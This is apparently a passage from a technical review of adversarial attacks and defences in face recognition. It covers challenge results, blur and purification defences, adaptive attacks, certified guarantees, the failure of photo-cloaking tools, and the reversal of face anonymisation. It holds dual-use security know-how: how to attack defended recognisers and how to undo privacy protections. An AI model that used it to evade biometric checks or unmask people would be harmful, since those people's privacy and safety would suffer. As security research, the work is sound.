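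The training data were CelebA and LFW photographs, both clean and altered by ten attack methods. For the final test, the organisers used a private set of good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications, with 11,000 pairs of the same person and 100,000 pairs of different people. They prepared the gradient attacks on a public ArcFace model, so no attack used information about the teams' systems.

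The test had four attacks. SI-FGSM averages its direction over several scaled copies of the image, and PI-FGSM concentrates noise in small patches. The other two don't need a recogniser. One changes the most significant bits of pixel values (flipping the top bit moves a value by 128 out of 255), and the other draws a grid of black lines over the face. Only three of the four attacks were new, because PI-FGSM was also among the ten training methods, although the organisers call the test attacks unseen.

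| Entry | Missed attacks (APCER) | False alarms (BPCER) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9995 |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9888 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0.4661 |

BioLab won with a small network trained to recognise each of the ten training attacks. The network added up its scores for all ten to decide whether an image had been attacked. BioLab's second entry used the same design with a different training time and threshold. It missed slightly fewer attacks but raised almost five times as many false alarms. Much of the difference between entries therefore reflects where each team set its threshold.

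The organisers ranked entries on these three measures and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, then added up the ranks. SaeidUCC's detector, which labelled every image clean, came first on false alarms and last on the other three measures.

Which detector is best also depends on how common attacks are. The published F1 scores are consistent with a test containing about 1.9 clean images for every attacked one. If instead one photograph in 10,000 were attacked, then among a million photographs BioLab's winning entry would catch nearly all 100 attacks but raise about 34,700 false alarms, so only one alarm in 350 would be real. Team-Roma's detector would catch 91 attacks and raise about 4,300 false alarms, so one alarm in 48 would be real. A border agency with few staff to check alarms might well prefer Team-Roma's detector.

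Most of the attacks Team-Roma missed were probably grid images. Its AUC was 0.77 on grid images, against 0.99 overall, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. A separate APCER for each attack would have shown this weakness, which the pooled rate hides.

### Recognising people despite an attack

Team-Roma won the second track with a FaceNet recogniser that blurred every photograph before computing an embedding. The Gradient Ascent team cleaned photographs with an image-restoration network first, and SaeidUCC used adversarial training. The table gives the attack success rate, then the equal error rate (EER). It shows Gradient Ascent's first entry; the second did about as well.

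| Test | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 4.1% | – / 12.9% | – / 39.2% |
| Dodging, black grid | 71.1% / 24.2% | 73.2% / 30.1% | 53.8% / 42.8% |
| Dodging, significant bits | 81.8% / 22.9% | 100.0% / 50.7% | 95.0% / 55.5% |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.6% / 11.7% | 27.6% / 16.7% | 41.2% / 39.7% |
| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.0% / 6.5% | 20.8% / 15.0% | 41.3% / 39.8% |
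| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.8% / 7.1% | 13.9% / 13.0% | 46.8% / 41.1% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.1% / 4.5% | 10.9% / 12.5% | 47.1% / 41.2% |

The organisers ranked systems by a robustness score, (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR). Team-Roma's overall EER under attack was 25.93% and its overall attack success rate was 30.84%, which gives

$$(1-0.2593)\times(1-0.3084)=0.7407\times0.6916=0.5123$$

Gradient Ascent's entries scored 0.4239 and 0.4193, and SaeidUCC scored 0.2393.

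This score depends on both resistance to attacks and recognition quality on clean photographs. Even if no attack worked, errors on clean photographs would limit Team-Roma to 0.959, Gradient Ascent to 0.871 and SaeidUCC to 0.608. Against PI-FGSM impersonation, Gradient Ascent let through 13.9% of attacks and Team-Roma 19.8%, yet their scores were almost equal (0.749 and 0.745) because Team-Roma makes fewer errors on clean photographs.

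SaeidUCC is the most extreme example of this effect. It has the highest robustness score against the grid, 0.264, although it could hardly tell people apart even without an attack. Many of the "successful" attacks on it were probably on pairs it would have got wrong anyway. Reporting the clean error rate, the error rate under attack and the attack success rate separately would avoid this confusion.

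The overall figures are also hard to reproduce. Team-Roma's published overall attack success rate is 30.84%, but a simple average of its six rates is 38.9%, and an average weighted by the stated number of images is about 19.5%. The overall EER is higher than the EER for any single attack. Pooling the altered genuine pairs with the altered impostor pairs could raise it, but the organisers do not explain how they combined the results.

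Tremoço and colleagues conclude that dodging is generally easier than impersonation. Results from the two attacks used for both goals support this for Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent but not for SaeidUCC. When Yang and colleagues tested C&W with full access to the recogniser, impersonation needed a smaller perturbation than dodging on 14 of 15 undefended models. Different match thresholds could explain the disagreement.

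### What a blur can stop

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. If a perturbation changes each pixel independently, most of it cancels out. A blur with a standard deviation of *s* pixels reduces such noise to about 0.28/*s* of its original size, so 14% remains at *s* = 2. The shape of a nose or an eye socket mostly survives because it extends over many pixels.

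The organisers prepared the gradient attacks without a blur, so the optimisation did not favour patterns that would survive one. An attacker who knew about the blur could include it in every optimisation step. Computing the gradient through a blur is easy because a blur is a weighted average, and the attack would then produce a smoother perturbation. Smooth perturbations are harder to remove, as Parlayıcı and colleagues found when they made one at low resolution and it survived a half-pixel shift.

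The blur may not fully explain Team-Roma's success either. The team's recogniser was a FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the attacks were generated using ArcFace and had to transfer to this different model. The challenge has no result for the same FaceNet without the blur. Tests in *DBLP* by Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) suggest that the benefit of blurring depends heavily on the recogniser. A heavy blur, with a standard deviation of 7, raised FaceNet's accuracy under attack from 0.3% to 51.4%, but ArcFace's only from 0% to 2.8%.

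The black grid is a different kind of test because it hides part of the face from people and networks alike, whereas a faint perturbation leaves the face intact for people and exploits how a particular network responds to it. The grid needs no surrogate and does not depend on transfer. Blurring cannot restore what the lines cover, and a recogniser might fail on the picture because part of the face is hidden, as it does when a face is behind a fence.

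Anyone looking at the picture would notice the lines, so a visa officer could ask for another photograph. The 71% success rate is useful evidence about damaged or partly covered photographs, but it is little evidence about covert attacks. Averaging it with the success rates of faint perturbations gives a number that doesn't describe either kind of attack.

### Attacking the whole defended system

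An adaptive attack targets the recogniser and its defence together. Let *P* be a purifier, *f* the recogniser and *ω* any random choices the purifier makes. To impersonate someone whose photograph is *t*, the attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* within the budget *ε* that maximises the average similarity over *K* runs of the purifier:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f(P(x+\delta;\omega_k)),f(t)\big)$$

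Averaging over a defence's random choices is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Without it, each step of the attack is fitted to one set of choices, and the next run may undo the progress. The results for random resizing in *RobFR* would be too favourable to the defence if the attacks did not average in this way.

Some defences, such as JPEG compression, include rounding steps that leave the attacker without useful gradients. The attacker can run the real defence forwards and use an approximation of it to compute gradients from the output back to the pixels. The crudest approximation treats the defence as if it left the image unchanged. A better one is a network trained to imitate the defence. If an attack fails only because the gradients are uninformative, the model is still vulnerable.

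Testing a random defence also requires a rule for counting successful attacks. If the defence blocks an altered photograph nine times out of ten, independently each time, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of getting in at least once.

Huang and colleagues tested their purifier, DBLP, on some of the face photographs in CelebA-HQ against PGD-10, a gradient attack with ten steps. DBLP works like DiffPure but in fewer steps, guided by a map of the picture's edges.

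| Defence | ArcFace | FaceNet | MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Heavy blur | 2.8% | 51.4% | 2.8% |
| SHIELD (JPEG compression) | 17.3% | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| OSCP (diffusion) | 86.8% | 97.8% | 84.9% |
| DBLP | 82.4% | 98.8% | 91.0% |

(Figures are accuracy under attack.)

If the attack was optimised against the recogniser alone, these figures show only that DBLP can remove perturbations made by an attacker who didn't expect it. Huang and colleagues' results on general photographs suggest the figures would be lower if the attacker optimised through the purifier. On ImageNet, at a budget of 8/255, DBLP's accuracy was 74.2% under 200 steps of ordinary PGD and 63.0% under only ten steps of Diff-PGD, an attack designed with diffusion models in mind.

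Stronger evidence on adaptive attacks also comes from general photographs, not faces. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked eight purifiers placed in front of an image classifier. The attacker could inspect the classifier but never used the target purifier. Their attack, PGDTransfer, instead used a simple substitute, a diffusion purifier with three denoising steps. It averaged over five random runs at each of its 40 steps, with a perturbation limit of only 4 out of 255.

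| Purifier (general photographs) | PGD, ignores the purifier | Treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 81.8% | 96.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

(Figures are attack success rates.)

Averaged over the eight purifiers, success rose from 16.5% with ordinary PGD to 79.5% with PGDTransfer. (Wang and colleagues give 80.4% because their average includes the classifier without a purifier.) A researcher who stopped at the first column would think DiffPure nearly unbreakable, and one who stopped at the second would still think it strong, even though the second attack already counts as adaptive. Success also depends on the substitute, and was only 7.4% against DiffPure when the substitute was a simple averaging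 filter.

Keeping a purifier secret gives weak protection, because an attacker can practise on a public one that behaves similarly. It is unclear whether the same figures would hold for faces, because a face recogniser has no fixed list of labels, and a purifier that redraws a face may change the person's apparent identity even in a photograph that nobody has attacked.

Some purifiers do better. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested image compression as a defence, again on ImageNet. Under the paper's strongest adaptive attack at a budget of 4/255, a classifier behind JPEG compression had an accuracy of 5.2%. Behind a learned compressor called MRIC, its accuracy was 26.7% with the plain setting and 39.0% with a setting that fills in realistic detail. At a budget of 16/255, accuracy with the realistic setting fell to 6.4%.

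The researchers argue that realistic reconstructions are genuinely harder to attack and don't just hide the gradients. But they tested MRIC against only one type of attack, so a stronger one might lower these figures. Invented detail is also riskier on a face than on a tree, because it could make the person look like someone else.

Räber and colleagues also describe a pattern in this field of testing improved defences only against old attacks. In 2023, for example, Lee and Kim defeated DiffPure and proposed an improved version, but tested it only with the attack that had beaten the original. This is a much easier test than an attack built for the new version.

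### What a certified guarantee covers

Certified defences try to end this cycle with a mathematical proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the system's decision. The most widely used method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of the photograph, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to each, and takes a majority vote on whether the face matches a given reference. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would vote with the majority, no change with a Euclidean size below

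$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the vote, where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The system can only estimate *p* from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower bound and the guarantee holds with, say, 99.9% confidence.

For faces, the guaranteed size is small. A crop of 112 × 112 pixels with three colour values each has 37,632 values, here scaled from 0 to 1. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 1.16. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly, each value changes by about 1.5 levels out of 255. Changing every value by 16 levels gives a size of 12.2, about ten times as large.

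Adding more noise raises *R* but makes faces harder to recognise. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies gave the same result, a guarantee against changes of up to 16 levels everywhere in the image would need a *σ* of about 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white and would leave no face visible.

A certificate also doesn't show that the decision is right. If the system wrongly matches two strangers, the proof may guarantee that small changes won't correct the mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pairs for which the decision is both correct and certified against changes up to a stated size.

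Visible attacks are usually too large for the guarantee to cover. For example, black lines that cover a tenth of the crop and change each covered value by 0.4 have a size of about 24.5. The guarantee also covers only the steps after the system adds noise. If the system adds noise after cropping, a perturbation that misleads the face detector may change the crop by more than *R*.

A certificate on the recogniser is bad for people who post protected photographs, because it proves that protective perturbations below a certain size cannot work. They would need the opposite guarantee, that no recogniser will match their photographs. Randomised smoothing cannot provide this, since its proof covers one fixed system and many others may process the photographs.

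### Photographs that cannot change after collection

The side that acts second can adapt to the other. Someone who alters a photograph to get past a checkpoint acts after the operator has chosen a recogniser, so the attacker can tune the alteration to it. A person who posts a protected photograph acts first and cannot update the perturbation once a company has copied the picture, but the company can change its recogniser at any time.

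Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested what this means for Fawkes and LowKey. They used the FaceScrub collection and repeated each experiment with 20 different people as the protected user. The tools altered every photograph the user had "posted", about 70% of the user's photographs. The recogniser then tried to identify the remaining, unaltered photographs by finding the closest posted picture. The error rate is the share of these that it assigned to the wrong person.

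The tools worked against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace, which had an error rate of 55% to 77% for protected users and 8% for everyone else. The researchers then retrained WebFace to resist the tools. They ran photographs of half the people in FaceScrub through the public versions of Fawkes and LowKey, and trained the recogniser to give the original and altered pictures the same name. After that, protected users were no harder to identify than the average person.

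This retraining is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker can respond to every change in the model, because the perturbations in the collected photographs stay fixed. The trainer also doesn't need to know how the tools work, only to be able to run them, which any tool meant for the public has to allow. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a secret random element for each user might prevent such retraining, but nobody had designed one, and it would not help against better recognisers in future.

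A company could also detect the protected photographs and ignore them. The researchers trained a detector on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It found 99.8% of the altered photographs, and 99.8% of those it flagged were altered. After filtering these out, the company would be left with any unprotected pictures of the same person. In a further test, a single unprotected photograph among a user's posted pictures greatly weakened the protection.

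The company may not even need to know that the tools exist. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, the recogniser its makers had used to prepare it. A new version in April 2021 raised the error rate to 100% on the recogniser used to prepare it and worked on several other established recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked on MagFace too, but failed against a recogniser that the researchers built by fine-tuning CLIP, although they knew of no real face recognition system that used CLIP.

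Updating Fawkes did not protect older photographs. When half of a user's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the old pictures were enough to identify the person. The error rate was 6% on a recogniser that the new version defeated completely.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their test differs from real use in ways that bias the results in both directions. Using a curated collection with one protected user at a time made the recogniser's job easier. They made it harder by counting only the top result, while police may look through 50, and by aligning all the photographs beforehand, so the perturbations did not have to withstand unfamiliar preprocessing.

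They conclude that these tools cannot protect people from companies that collect photographs, and that only legislation can. The experiments support the first claim for anyone whose pictures stay in a database for years, but they are less relevant to someone who wants to avoid a casual search this month by a service that has not retrained its model.

### Reversing anonymisation

Opponents can also study a photo anonymisation method after publication. Researchers have long distinguished a naive test, which compares an anonymised face with clear photographs, from a "parrot" test, which compares it with other anonymised faces. Suppose a newspaper pixelates a picture of one of ten colleagues. A recogniser may find no match among their clear photographs, but anyone can pixelate those photographs in the same way and look for the closest match.

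Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2022), in *Fantômas*, tested a third approach, which tries to restore the face before recognising it. The attacker knows that a picture has been anonymised and can run the anonymiser, but doesn't know how it works. Their example is a social network that automatically obscures bystanders' faces. The attacker uploads a public collection of photographs, receives the anonymised versions, and trains a network to turn each one back into the original. The network then restores pictures of other people, and an ordinary recogniser compares the results with clear photographs.

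Of the 15 methods tested, 11 could be at least partly reversed. Across all 15, three recognisers identified the person in a restored face 49.2% of the time on average when comparing it with clear photographs, and 27.1% when comparing it with anonymised ones. The restored faces therefore resemble real photographs more than anonymised ones.

Todt and colleagues describe two ways to reverse anonymisation. Inversion undoes the operation, and can be perfect if the anonymiser only rearranged the picture. Reconstruction uses what remains to guess what is missing, for example by giving a hidden eye the colour of the visible one. Because reconstruction can produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody, they measure identification rather than image quality.

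"Partly reversible" means only that the recogniser identifies more people after restoration than before. It does not mean that an attacker can name half the people hidden by any given method. The test also deliberately favours the attacker by using clear, high-quality faces that are easy to tell apart. The four methods that resisted this network might still fail against a better one.

The same group later released SEBA, a software framework for evaluating anonymisers. Designers can use it to run strong tests of this kind, including tests with recognisers trained on anonymised data, and weigh the results against how useful the pictures remain.

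### What has changed since 2021

Newer perturbations can fool current services again. In Parlayıcı and colleagues' 2026 tests, attacks prepared through alignment hid most photographs from Face++ and Rekognition. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues expected this. They pointed out that someone could design a perturbation against CLIP too, which would work until the next recogniser arrived. The 2026 tests cannot show how long the protection will last.

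Recognisers have also improved. In the same study, attacks not designed to withstand alignment hid far fewer aligned photographs from three newer recognisers than from the four older ones. This fits the view that perturbations made for older recognisers become less effective over time.

Cleaning a large collection of photographs has become much faster. According to Huang and colleagues, DiffPure takes about 53 seconds per image and DBLP about 0.2. Processing a million photographs one after another would therefore take about 20 months with DiffPure and a little over two days with DBLP. If fast purifiers also remove protective perturbations from faces, a company could clean its old photographs without retraining its recogniser. To test a protection tool for long-term use, researchers would therefore have to keep the protected files unchanged and run them through purifiers and recognisers released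 after the tool.
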